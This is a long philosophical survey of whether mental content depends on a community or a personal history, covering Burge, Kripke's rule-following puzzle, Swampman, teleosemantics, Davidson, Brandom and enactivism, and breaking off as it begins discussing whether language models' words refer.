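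In lectures published in 1972, the philosopher Saul Kripke described how such connections work for names. Many people who use the name "Feynman" know only that he was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others. They still refer to Richard Feynman because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who knew him. Speakers need not remember where they heard the name, but each must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain to the emperor.

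On Kripke's account, social history helps fix what a name refers to, through the chain of people who pass the name on. The links in this chain depend on what people intend as well as on the sounds they hear. The chain also needs a beginning, and Feynman's parents could name him without having heard anyone else use that name for him.

### Same behaviour, same concept

Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, challenged the claim that the man with the sore thigh believes he has arthritis there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Crane argues that the man is disposed to use the word "arthritis" in exactly the same way in both communities, so there is no reason to think his concepts differ. In both, he has the concept of tharthritis and lacks the concept of arthritis, and his belief about his thigh is the same and is true. The only difference is that in our community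 he uses the wrong word to express it.

Crane's view explains why the man applies the word to his thigh at all, but it has trouble explaining why he gives up his belief at the doctor's. If the belief was true all along, he should insist that he does have in his thigh what he thought he had, and ask only for its proper name. A more stubborn patient might say, "Call it what you like, it's the same thing I have in my hands." Crane's description fits that patient better than Burge's description does.

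An externalist can also question whether people with the same dispositions must have the same concept. In both communities the man is disposed to let doctors correct his use of "arthritis", but the doctors in each would correct it differently. Similarly, two drivers may both be disposed to keep to the local speed limit, but the limit may be 50 in one town and 30 in the next.

An internalist could reply that the man then has the same thought in both places, namely that he has in his thigh whatever the local doctors call "arthritis". Like Alfred's thought about the apple, this thought would have one content that applies to different things. In *Other Bodies*, Burge rejects a similar proposal, on which "water" means the same liquid as the stuff people around here call "water". He argues that "here" refers to different things in different places, whereas "water" in English does not. He is probably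 right about "water", but the internalist's description seems quite natural for somebody who has only just overheard "arthritis" and knows nothing else about it.

Davidson, who had once believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis, raised a different objection to Burge. He imagined that he and a better-informed friend both said that Carl had arthritis, and that a third person reported this by telephone to a distant doctor. To avoid misleading the doctor, the caller might have to add that Davidson thought only calcium deposits could cause it. Davidson concluded that the simple report was not quite right. Burge could answer that the report was true but incomplete, as true reports often are.

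Pitt makes a more general criticism. People report one another's beliefs mainly to predict behavior, and a rough report is often good enough for that. It can therefore be natural to say that the man believes he has arthritis in his thigh even if this is not literally true. Pitt shows that Burge cannot conclude that the report is true just because it is natural to make, but the man's readiness to admit a mistake is still evidence for Burge's view.

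### Content for explaining what people do

Other internalists accept the report as true but deny that it captures what is in the man's mind. The philosopher Brian Loar distinguished a belief's social content, which the words used to report it express, from its psychological content, which explains what the believer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a patient called Jane, who has learned that the French word "arthrite" means an illness of the joints. She thinks the English word "arthritis" has a wider meaning and does not realise that the two words name the same illness. She believes she has "arthrite" in her knee and "arthritis" in her thigh. When a French doctor offers her a cure for "arthrite", she gladly takes it but keeps looking for a treatment for her thigh.

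The sentence "Jane believes that she has arthritis" correctly reports both of Jane's beliefs, yet they lead her to act differently. Loar concluded that such reports do not capture psychological content. He also held that this content does not depend on the community, so it would be the same in Burge's two situations.

The example supports Loar's distinction, but it does not show that psychological content is independent of the outside world. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, among others, has argued that this content might still depend on a person's surroundings. Jane's own way of thinking about her illness involves knees, thighs and doctors, and her contact with these things might be part of why her thoughts are about them.

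Pitt criticises Loar from an internalist position for keeping social content at all. In his example, Paul believes that some of the animals people call cats are really giant salamanders. He sees one in his neighbour's garden and mutters, "There's that cat again." His aunt overhears him and reports that he believes there is a cat in the garden. On Loar's theory, Paul's single belief has the social content that a feline mammal is there and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there. Paul knows that nothing can be both, so the theory gives one belief two contradictory contents. That result seems hard to accept just to keep the aunt's report literally true.

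Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, offered another way of giving duplicates something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) defines narrow content as content that does not depend on an individual's environment. Content that does is called wide. In 1987 Fodor proposed that a thought's narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense, which takes the thinker's surroundings as input and gives a wide content as output. If *f* is the function for the thoughts people express with "water", then

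*f*(Earth) = H2O and *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

The twins share *f* but think about different liquids because they live in different places. One could treat the two communities in Burge's example the same way.

Critics replied that narrow content of this kind is not content at all. A function from places to contents is not true or false until a place is specified, and nobody has put into words what the twins are supposed to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stalnaker's view that narrow content is only the role a state plays in the thinker's internal processing. An internalist might accept that as enough to explain behaviour, but would then have given up the claim that the twins think the same thing. By 1994 Fodor had decided that psychology probably did not need narrow content.

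Other philosophers have tried to base narrow content on conscious experience, or on what thinkers can work out about their own thoughts without investigating the world. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne criticised these attempts systematically in 2018, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of them works.

People want narrow content largely because they worry that wide content explains nothing, since the man will rub the same ointment on his thigh in both communities. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that wide content helps us understand what people do over a longer period, because their actions involve exchanges with the world around them. After his appointment, the man in our community goes for more tests, while the man in the other community may go home with pills for his arthritis. We can predict this if we know which illness each man has in mind and how his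 doctor uses the word "arthritis".

### Concepts that nobody has explained

Burge thinks his argument applies to any concept of public things that people typically learn about by experience, such as arthritis and sofas. Loar suggested that it applies only to concepts for which people defer to others. If Loar is right, one might expect people who half understand a concept to have it only because someone else understands it fully.

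Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, argues that people can think with concepts they only partly grasp even when they defer to nobody. A judge who had never read any economics, and who did not know that anybody else used the concept of expected utility, might have reasoned that a precaution was worth taking if its expected utility was greater than its cost. When Newton developed the calculus, his thoughts about the limits of mathematical series were often correct. Yet he was confused when he tried to explain what a limit was, and nobody else at the time could have corrected him.

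If Newton was thinking about limits, his community cannot have supplied the content by understanding it for him. Greenberg calls deference a "red herring". He accepts Burge's claim that people can have thoughts they don't fully understand, but thinks philosophers conclude too quickly that society makes up for what the individual lacks. A critic might reply that Newton had a vaguer concept, which later mathematicians replaced with a better one. That reply is harder to believe if Newton was often right about limits, because it leaves unclear what he was right about.

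It is also hard to construct a case like Burge's for some thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples that something exists and that what will be, will be. Suppose a woman believes that something exists, and the people around her exact duplicate use "exist" and "something" in slightly unusual ways. It is hard to imagine that her duplicate would therefore lack the belief. Some basic logical notions may not depend on deference to other people, and the arguments about water and arthritis give no reason to think they do.

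The girl's thought that there are seven cups may combine both sorts of concept. Her idea of a cup could depend on how her neighbours use the word for borderline cases such as tumblers. It is less clear how they could use "seven" differently without her hearing the difference. If they used it for groups of eight, her father would have had to count eight cups and stop at "seven", and she would have learned a different counting routine. So Burge's argument does not obviously apply to numbers that she can count for herself.

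### Moving house without noticing

In Burge's example, the community's use of "arthritis" differs throughout the man's life, so we can't tell from it whether past or present usage matters. Many externalists give weight to both, as in the case of the family that moves to another town. Suppose somebody secretly moves a woman from Earth to Twin Earth in her sleep, and the next morning she looks at a lake and thinks there is water nearby. On this view, she is still thinking about water, and is wrong, but after enough years she would be thinking about the local liquid.

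In 1989 the philosopher Paul Boghossian used such cases to argue that externalism threatens people's knowledge of their own minds. The woman never notices the move, so she cannot tell by reflection whether she is having the kind of thought she used to have. Burge had defended self-knowledge a year earlier with an argument that also applies to her. She cannot be wrong when she thinks "I am thinking that there is water around", because thinking this includes thinking that there is water around, and whatever fixes the content of the included thought also fixes the content of the whole. This is a good answer to the charge that she doesn't know what she is thinking now, but it doesn't show that she can know whether she thought the same thing ten years ago. An externalist probably has to accept that she might not know this.

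### A man with no past

Burge kept the man's past the same, at least as a series of sounds and responses, and changed the community. In 1987 Davidson did the reverse. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he called Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles. None of the friends can tell the difference.

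Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and could not remember Davidson's house. Most philosophers would agree, since remembering a house requires having encountered it. But Davidson went much further and said that Swampman meant nothing by his words and had no thoughts at all.

Davidson argued that the most basic words and thoughts get their content from what has caused people to use them. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, regularly prompts somebody to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon." People can learn other words without meeting the things they stand for, but he held that all language and thought must ultimately rest on such direct connections. Nothing has ever prompted Swampman to say "house", so the word means nothing when he says it. Davidson thought Swampman could build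 up the connections he needs over time and begin to think, so his strange origin is not itself the problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is not clear why this should apply to every thought. Some philosophers believe that the contents of certain thoughts depend only on their role in reasoning. If they are right, Swampman might be able to think, as soon as he stands up, that something exists.

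Swampman lacks every kind of past, so the case cannot show that thinking requires a past with other people. Davidson did believe that it does, but for separate reasons, which concern how two creatures respond to each other and to a shared world. Isolating the effect of social history would require comparing two identical people with long experience of the world, only one of whom had ever interacted with other people.

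### How a rat learns that a thud means an apple

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed theories on which content requires a past but not other people. On such a theory, a frog's state represents flies, and not bees, if evolution or learning selected it for tracking flies. This selection can take place over many generations or within one animal's life (Peters 2014, *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*).

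Suppose a young rat lives under a shed beside an apple tree. Whenever something lands on the grass with a thud, a certain group of cells in its brain becomes active. At first this activity has little effect on what the rat does. In autumn most thuds come from falling apples, so the activity is a fairly reliable sign of an apple. One evening the rat happens to run to the tree just after a thud, finds an apple and eats it. The food strengthens the connection between the activity and running to the tree. After a dozen such evenings the rat runs to the tree whenever it hears a thud.

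On Dretske's account, learning has given the brain activity the job of indicating fallen apples. If the thuds had not come from falling apples, the rat would have found no food and the connection would not have grown stronger. The rat can now also be wrong, as when a child drops a tennis ball, the same cells become active, and the rat runs to the tree for nothing. Its brain has represented an apple where there was only a ball, because the rat learned to run by finding apples.

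Dretske also answered the worry that content makes no difference to behaviour. The physical properties of the rat's brain cells explain why its legs move when it hears a thud. But those cells came to move its legs only because their activity used to indicate apples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske thought that a person's intention to drink water explains the raising of a glass in a similar way. The content explains how a brain state came to cause the movement.

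The activity was a sign of an apple, of food and of a thud, so it isn't obvious which of these it represents. Millikan answers by asking what the world had to be like for the resulting behaviour to succeed. Running to the tree succeeded only when there was something to eat, so the activity represents food, whatever noise set it off. On her account, a state can represent something without being a reliable sign of it. Beavers slap the water with their tails when something alarms them, and other beavers dive. Most of the alarms may be false, but the slap still means danger, because diving has helped beavers only when danger was near.

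The beavers' signal depends on a history with other beavers, but the rat learned about thuds on its own. A trainer could have produced the same result by ringing a bell and giving the rat an apple, and Dretske would describe what happened in the rat's brain in the same way. On this view, other people matter to content when they happen to supply the signals or rewards, as the girl's father did when he praised her for counting correctly.

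### Is Swampman a good objection?

If a state needs a history to represent anything, Swampman's brain represents nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to believe because Swampman can discuss philosophy and find his way to the shops, and they conclude that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's are wrong.

Millikan, David Papineau and others reply that their theories are about real creatures. Papineau compares the objection to arguing that water is not H2O because we can imagine a world with a different liquid in its rivers. But he accepts that actual Swampmen would count against his theory. Nobody is likely to meet one, although developers do make exact copies of AI systems.

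Peters argues that some real creatures, like Swampman, have had brain activity that was not selected for its effects. Suppose a rat is born with a mutation that makes it run towards every thud. It finds fallen apples, eats well and has many pups, which inherit the mutation. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the brain activity that follows a thud represents apples in the pups, because it has been selected for its effects, but represents nothing in their mother, even though she behaves in the same way. Peters thinks that something like this must have happened when representation first evolved, so Millikan and Papineau cannot dismiss the problem as fiction.

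This is a good reply to Papineau, but the result may not be very damaging. When the mother rat first ran towards a thud, she found an apple there by luck. It isn't absurd to say that her brain did not yet represent apples, and that this changed over a few generations. It is much harder to say that a man who seems to be explaining a proof is not thinking about anything. The rat is real, but her case provokes a weaker reaction.

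Dretske tried to weaken the reaction with a story about a car. A whirlwind in a junkyard throws together an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on its fuel gauge moves with the petrol level, but nobody designed the gauge to measure anything. Dretske expected people to agree that the needle therefore doesn't represent the petrol level, and to say the same of Swampman's brain. However, people design and read ordinary fuel gauges, whereas nobody has to read a brain for its owner to think, so one can accept his conclusion about the gauge and still believe that Swampman has thoughts.

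Ryder, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, tries to explain why Swampman seems to think. Ryder compares the brain to a machine that makes scale models of whatever people put into it. Given a hat, the machine makes a model of that hat. If it breaks down and spits out a lump that looks like Elvis Presley, the lump is not a model of Elvis. Davidson's experience of his house produced a model of it in his brain. Swampman's brain contains a structure that matches the house equally well by accident, and he can use it to find the kitchen. We can therefore explain what he does in almost the same words we would use for Davidson, even if Swampman's brain states are not true or false.

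According to Ryder, the two men differ in whether we can identify their mistakes. If Davidson's idea of a beech fits elms just as well, we can look at which trees produced it and say that he has some false beliefs about beeches. We could not use Swampman's past to work out which trees his idea is about. If somebody took both men to a planet that was only roughly like Earth, we could say which of Davidson's judgements were mistaken, but we would have no basis for doing so with Swampman. This is a better argument than the one about the car, because it concerns the possibility of error, and a thought that could not be wrong would hardly have content.

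An internalist can reply that Swampman makes mistakes by his own standards. If he expects the kitchen behind a door and walks into a cupboard, he will look surprised and try another door. That seems enough to count as a simple kind of error. But reactions like this may not make his idea of a beech about beeches and not elms, since he could go through life without noticing the difference. Swampman might therefore have some thoughts with definite contents while lacking many of Davidson's.

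### Community and past

A theory can hold that mental content depends on a community, a past, both or neither. *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014) describes Burge's view that many kinds of mental state depend on relations to the physical environment or, in some cases, the social one. So even the best-known defender of social externalism does not claim that all content depends on a community. The table gives each philosopher's answer for the kind of content discussed above.

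| Position | Does content need a community? | Does it need a past? |
|---|---|---|
| Burge | In many cases | The arthritis case leaves this open |
| Putnam, on words such as "water" and "elm" | Often, because speakers rely on experts | Usually some contact with the thing, direct or through others |
| Kripke, on names | Yes, for people who get the name from others | Yes |
| Davidson | Yes, at least one other creature | Yes |
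| Dretske | No | Yes, a past of learning |
| Millikan | No | Yes, a past of evolution or learning |
| Crane | No | No, if having the same dispositions is enough |
| Loar, on psychological content | No | No |
| Fodor in 1987, on narrow content | No | No |

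## Whether there can be right and wrong thinking without other people

Philosophers who agree about little else in this debate accept that a state has content only if it can fit or fail to fit the facts. The girl's thought that there are seven cups, for example, fails to fit them if there is an eighth behind the milk. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) treated this as the essential feature of meaning. It also applies to states other than beliefs, such as intentions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday fails to do what she intended if she stays home to mark exams.

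Some philosophers argue that nobody can be right or wrong without other people. If they are correct, a girl who grew up alone could not think that there are seven cups, however clever she was, because nothing would count as her getting the number wrong. That would establish the stronger sense of the necessity claim.

### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

The best-known argument of this kind is in Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of every formulation.

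Suppose a woman has done thousands of sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
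| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic accepts her arithmetic and lets her remember everything she has ever done and thought. He asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus, since all her past sums fit both functions. She might reply that she learned to add by putting two heaps of beans together and counting them. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting except when one of the heaps had 57 beans or more. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying that a person's past contains only a finite number of examples of the function.

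This counts against the view that a history of lessons is enough to fix what a learner means. The girl's father practised with her on cups, stairs and peas, but everything they said and did fits many rules that give different answers in later cases. Describing the lessons as lessons in counting would rule out quounting, but it would assume that we know what the father meant, and the sceptic can question that too. Nearly all children who learn to add go on to say 125, probably partly because of what human beings are like before they are taught anything. So even in arithmetic, lessons cannot fully fix what a learner means without some contribution from the learner's own nature.

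An internalist might hope that the woman's brain settles the matter. She is disposed to answer 125, and perhaps meaning plus just is having such dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three problems with this:

- Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them.
- People can be disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he says that 19 + 19 is 28, and the theory implies that he is correctly computing some other function.
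- A disposition is a fact about what she will say, whereas what she means should settle what she ought to say.

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, defended dispositions against the first two problems. A glass's fragility extends even to a planet it could never reach, because fragility concerns what would happen if the glass got there. In the same way, the woman has procedures that would lead to the right answer if she could repeat them often enough. Boghossian replied in a later paper that she would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

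Blackburn's answer about mistakes is more convincing. People are disposed to withdraw answers as well as give them. If Smith says that 19 + 19 is 28 and then counts out two rows of 19 beans, he will probably change his answer to 38, even if he is alone.

However, Blackburn also described two physically identical calculators. The makers of one wanted it to add, but a hardware fault makes it compute something else. The makers of the other wanted it to compute just that. The same answer is a mistake on the first machine and correct on the second, so the standard comes from outside the machines. If people were like calculators in this respect, two intrinsically identical people could mean different things. But calculators have makers with purposes, and it is not obvious that the woman needs anyone else to set the standard for her.

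The philosopher David Lewis thought the sceptic's puzzle had a simpler solution. He held that addition is the more natural thing to mean because adding goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, and quadding does not. Boghossian objected that it is unclear what "natural" could mean for both physical properties and mathematical functions. If Lewis was right, though, the woman can mean plus without a teacher or a community.

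### What a community could add

Kripke's Wittgenstein agrees with the sceptic that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus, and asks instead when people are justified in saying that she does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the example of a customer who hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples". The grocer counts aloud to five, taking an apple at each word. The customer can say that the grocer means five by "five" because the grocer does what other people would do. If he handed over thirty apples, or a melon, people would stop saying that he means five.

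A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth might call some things "green". If he feels sure that the word applies to a blue shell, nobody is there to disagree, and whatever seems right to him is right. Wittgenstein thought that in such a case we cannot talk about "right" at all. In a community, Crusoe could be wrong, because the others would not call the shell green.

Kripke allowed that someone who is physically alone can follow rules. He thought that when we say a castaway like Crusoe follows a rule, we are applying our own community's tests to him. So on Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, Crusoe need not have met anyone, as long as we could compare his answers with ours.

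Wright (1984) stresses that, for Wittgenstein, the solitary speaker and the community are in different predicaments. Blackburn argued that they share the same one, because a community has also done only a finite number of sums, so its past use fits both plus and quus. He compared the members of a community to one person at different moments. The sceptic can ask what makes a woman on Tuesday faithful to the rule she adopted on Monday, or what makes one neighbour faithful to another's rule. If the neighbours may answer that they simply regard one another as meaning plus, the woman may regard herself that way too.

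Agreement with other people does not set the standard for judgements. If everybody else suddenly said that 57 + 68 is 5, somebody who went on saying 125 would still be right. Agreement could set the standard in some other activities. Blackburn imagined an orchestra without scores, in which a note is wrong only if it clashes with what the others are playing.

Boghossian added that even a correct description of when we say that people mean something would show only that our language involves a community, not that every possible language must. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, commentators on Wittgenstein, argued in 1984 that a practice requires many occasions but not many people.

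It is easy to imagine someone who has always lived alone making mistakes. Suppose the castaway child sets aside one shell for each egg in a nest. The next day she matches the shells with the eggs again and has a shell left over. She searches the grass in case an egg has rolled away, then remembers that she put down two shells for the speckled one, and throws a shell back. She seems to have corrected herself. A follower of Kripke could ask what makes one shell for each egg her rule, rather than some stranger rule that has given the same results so far. That is a good question, but a village of people matching shells with eggs could not answer it any better. The community argument therefore does not show that mistakes require other people, although other people make mistakes much easier to notice.

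McDowell rejected the puzzle's assumption that understanding a word means interpreting it, because each interpretation would then need another, without end. Someone following a signpost normally just goes where it points, because she grew up with the custom. On this view, her past training in a shared custom is what matters, so she can follow signposts alone on a deserted moor. McDowell's answer explains why the woman does not need to interpret "plus" before she adds. It is less clear why the custom has to be shared with other people, since the castaway has habits too.

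### Two creatures and a cup

Claudine Verheggen, a philosopher who has defended Davidson's views on this subject, distinguishes two ways in which language could be social. Speakers might have to mean by their words what some community means by them, or they might only need to have used some of their words to communicate with somebody. Davidson held the second view. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001), he held that people can communicate without speaking as others do, but that a thinker must understand a second person and be understood by one.

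Davidson's argument begins with the causes of what people say. Suppose an eighteen-month-old girl says "cup" whenever her father puts one in front of her. The cup causes her to say the word, but so do the light it reflects and the activity this light produces in her eyes. If we look only at the girl, it is hard to say which of these causes she is talking about. Her father also responds to the cup, and each of them responds to the other's response. If we draw a line from each person to what they are responding to, the lines meet at the cup. Davidson called this three-way relation triangulation, and he thought it gives words their content rather than just helping the girl work out a meaning that was already there.

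Triangulation is also meant to explain how the girl could get the idea of a mistake. She says "cup" when she sees a flowerpot, and her father looks puzzled and says "pot". Their responses usually match, but this time they differ. Davidson believed that every thought requires the idea of objective truth, which is the idea that something may be so whatever anyone thinks. He also believed that only creatures who communicate can have this idea.

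Critics complain that this is circular. Two dogs may bark at a cat while each notices the other barking. The dogs and the cat form a triangle, but few people would conclude that the dogs have the idea of objective truth. If Davidson requires the two creatures to talk to each other, he seems to assume the thoughts he wanted to explain. Verheggen accepts that nobody can explain thought in terms that don't already involve it. She claims only that triangulation is necessary for thought. This answers the charge of circularity, but we then need a good reason to believe that triangulation is necessary.

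Locating the cause of a thought does not seem to be a good enough reason to require other people. The castaway can see an egg from two sides, reach for it and feel it in her hand, and these lines also meet at the egg, not in her eyes. Davidson would say she still lacks the idea of being wrong, so his case rests mainly on that idea.

Davidson wrote that people cannot believe something without knowing that they may be wrong about it. This requirement may be too strict. Many parents would say that a two-year-old believes there is a biscuit in the tin, but would be less sure that she knows she may be wrong. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, argues that people could keep track of other people's beliefs without knowing that beliefs can be false. For example, Tom thinks it is dry outside, and Molly thinks it is raining. Tom may know how people come to have a belief like Molly's and expect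 her to take an umbrella. To predict what she will do, he needs to know that she believes something different from him, but he doesn't need to think that either of them is wrong.

Butterfill compares Tom to somebody who finds her way round Bielefeld with a map but has no idea why following it works. She can tell a good map from a bad one by whether it gets her where she wants to go. Similarly, one could define a true belief as one that normally leads to successful action, as Millikan and Papineau do, without mentioning a second person. Butterfill thinks this definition leaves something out, because the truth of a belief should explain why acting on it is reasonable. He argues only that somebody could track beliefs in this simpler way. But if somebody can do that without understanding falsehood, Davidson's requirement for having any belief at all looks very strict.

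Davidson said that his considerations were not a proof and that they depended partly on what we know about creatures like us. He also thought that we have no good vocabulary for the stage between a baby who cannot yet think and a child who can. This weakens his case a little, because some of what happens at that stage might be a simple kind of thought.

### Keeping score of what people say

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom explains meaning through the commitments speakers take on when they make claims. A speaker may or may not be entitled to these commitments. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game.

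Suppose Mira and Jonas are laying the table for dinner, and Mira says there are seven cups. Jonas takes her to be committed to there being more than six cups and too few for eight guests. If she adds that eight guests can each have one, he will expect her to take something back. He asks how she knows, and she says she counted them. He accepts this and passes her claim on to a guest. If the guest asks for a reason, Jonas can refer the guest to Mira. Then he moves the milk and finds another cup.

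| What happens | Mira's commitment, as Jonas sees it | Is she entitled to it, in his view? | Jonas's own commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira says "seven" | Seven cups | He asks for her reason | None yet |
| She says she counted | Seven cups | Yes | Seven cups |
| He finds another cup | Seven cups | No | Eight cups |
| She counts again | Eight cups | Yes | Eight cups |

When Jonas finds the last cup, he has to distinguish what Mira is committed to from what he takes to be true. Brandom can therefore explain the difference between thinking something and being right about it without letting the majority decide who is right. Mira keeps score on Jonas too, and there is no official scorer. A parrot that says "seven cups" does not take part in this practice, because it does not treat anything as a reason for what it says or as following from it.

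This describes well what people do when they take a claim seriously. But if we describe their moves without assuming what their words mean, the moves may be only what Daniel Whiting calls "normatively constrained noise- or mark-makings". The sceptic can then object again that all the scores Mira and Jonas have kept so far may fit both plus and quus. Brandom also needs scorekeepers who can treat somebody as committed before they themselves have thoughts with content. Jonas can show in practice that he holds Mira to her word, for example by sending away the eighth guest, but it is hard to describe this as holding her to something without crediting him with a thought.

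Hannah Ginsborg tries to explain how there can be a standard of correctness without other people keeping score. On her view, somebody means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate, even if she doesn't know a rule first. The castaway could do this alone, since she can feel that one shell for each egg is the right way to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Ginsborg's account or Brandom's rules out the sceptic's strange functions. If neither does, the sceptic's puzzle gives no reason to prefer the social account.

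Brandom's account requires speakers to take part in a practice of holding one another to what they say. It does not obviously require them to have learned the practice from anyone, and it leaves open whether AI systems could be held to commitments.

### Skill before content

Davidson and Brandom concentrate on creatures that talk, while the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin start with animals and babies. They argue that these creatures perceive, learn and act skilfully without representing the world as being any particular way, and that much of what adults do is like this too. On their view, a tennis player can return a serve by responding to the ball, without anything in her representing its speed truly or falsely.

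Zahidi (2018), in *How to Leave Descartes Behind*, explains Hutto and Myin's reasoning. If brains contain representations, something in nature must give those representations their content. Hutto and Myin consider theories like Dretske's and Millikan's the most promising attempts to identify it, and they think these theories fail. When a rat runs to a tennis ball as if it were an apple, Dretske says that the rat's brain mistook the ball for an apple. Hutto and Myin can say simply that the rat ran for nothing, because an action can fail without the brain representing anything falsely.

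*Evolving Enactivism* (2017) argues that content arrives with social practices in which people make claims and others can call them right or wrong. This fits a girl's first attempts at counting quite well. At two, she may recite the numbers badly by skipping "four", but she is not yet saying anything false about how many cups there are. When she later says that there are seven cups, her father can tell her that there are eight.

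Animals are a harder test. Leontiev described fish that had learned to swim round a barrier to reach food and kept making the detour after the barrier was gone. Mammals given the same task did not. The fish's detour is easy to treat as a habit without content. Hutto and Myin can also say that the mammals respond flexibly to separate things, since they allow that animals can be directed at objects without representing them.

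But suppose a dog buries a bone under a hedge, and a fox takes it during the night. In the morning the dog digs under the hedge, stops, sniffs and starts to dig somewhere else. We would naturally say that the dog was wrong about where the bone was. There is no bone there for it to respond to, and it changes what it is doing when it doesn't find one. This looks more like a mistaken expectation than a mere mismatch, such as a key in the wrong lock. Babies who look longer when somebody acts unexpectedly raise the same difficulty, although a long look is weaker evidence than the dog's change in behaviour.

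Hutto and Myin could insist that something counts as content only if others can challenge it as a claim. Content would then require other people more or less by definition, and the interesting question would be what the dog has instead. If they accept a weaker standard, such as noticing that an expectation has failed, the dog seems to meet it on its own.

They also have to explain how a child without content learns to make claims. Drain (2018), in *Cognition, Activity, and Content*, points out that they refer to language as a support for this change but say little about how it happens. He suggests they could learn from Leontiev, who agreed that specifically human content has a social origin but thought it began with shared work. In Leontiev's best-known example, a hungry man beats the bushes and drives the game away from himself, which makes sense only because other hunters are waiting further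 on. The man has to understand how his action fits with theirs. Leontiev thought that things acquire a socially shared significance in such activities before anyone puts it into words, and that language then carries this significance.

Leontiev answered the objection that people cannot work together like this unless they already have human minds. He argued that activity changes first and the mind follows. Our ancestors already walked upright, had skilful hands, lived in groups and perceived objects, and a new way of life then required a new kind of awareness. This explains more than Hutto and Myin do, but it is mainly about how the species changed. It doesn't explain how the girl gets from reciting numbers to thinking that there are seven cups.

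Leontiev also believed that social life transforms human perception, whereas Hutto and Myin think that adults still perceive mostly as other animals do. Leontiev cited experiments with lenses that turn the image on the retina upside down. People who wore them explored their surroundings and gradually adapted, while apes became inactive. This difference may have little to do with shared meanings, because someone can tell a person what the lenses do and when they will come off, while an ape may just be frightened.

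Zahidi worries that the activity approach seems to leave animals without minds, and he recommends solving this with Hutto and Myin's distinction between basic minds and minds formed by culture. Ilyenkov needs this solution more than Leontiev does, because Leontiev thought that animals perceive objects and could not find their way about otherwise.

### Alone from birth, alone from forty, new in town

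These philosophers disagree about when other people have to be involved. Suppose one woman has lived alone since birth. Another had an ordinary life until she was shipwrecked on an island at forty. A third came into being by chance this morning, like Swampman, and has just walked into a busy town.

Blackburn, Baker and Hacker would accept that the first woman can follow rules, provided that she has a regular practice and can make mistakes in it. Kripke's Wittgenstein would let us say that any of the three women means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough. He requires only that we could check her answers, but he would not let us say that she means plus when we consider her entirely by herself.

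Davidson holds that thought requires past interaction with other people. The woman on the island can go on thinking because she has already triangulated with others. The woman in the town cannot think yet, but she may begin to after dealing with her neighbours for a while. McDowell and Leontiev would also say that the woman on the island can think, because she grew up with other people's customs and activities. Neither explains how the woman in the town could have a human mind without an upbringing.

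Brandom's theory is more favorable to the newcomer. If she gives reasons, accepts corrections and holds the townspeople to what they say, she seems to take part in the practice from the start. The shipwrecked woman is harder for him to explain, because nobody is keeping score on her. He could say that she still holds herself to standards she and others set together.

Hutto and Myin would say that the woman who has always been alone has skills but no mental content. The shipwrecked woman learned to make claims among other people, so she can presumably still make them. Hutto and Myin hold that minds with content can continue to exist only if social practices are kept up, but this may require only that the community keep them up, not every member. Their theory does not clearly settle whether the newcomer's first remark already has content or whether she must first spend some time among people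 who can tell her that she is wrong.

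## Whether language models' words mean what human speakers' words mean

Luke, a student, reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has never heard of Peano, but he believes the sentence and texts it to a friend. He is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. The friend is at a picnic, where some ants happen to have left a trail in the sand that looks exactly like Luke's message.

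Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare language models with a speaker, Luke, who says something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and with ants, who say nothing even though somebody could read their trail as a sentence. They ask whether a language model that produces Luke's words has also made a false statement about Peano, or has only produced something that looks like one.

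### One false sentence about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument goes roughly like this:

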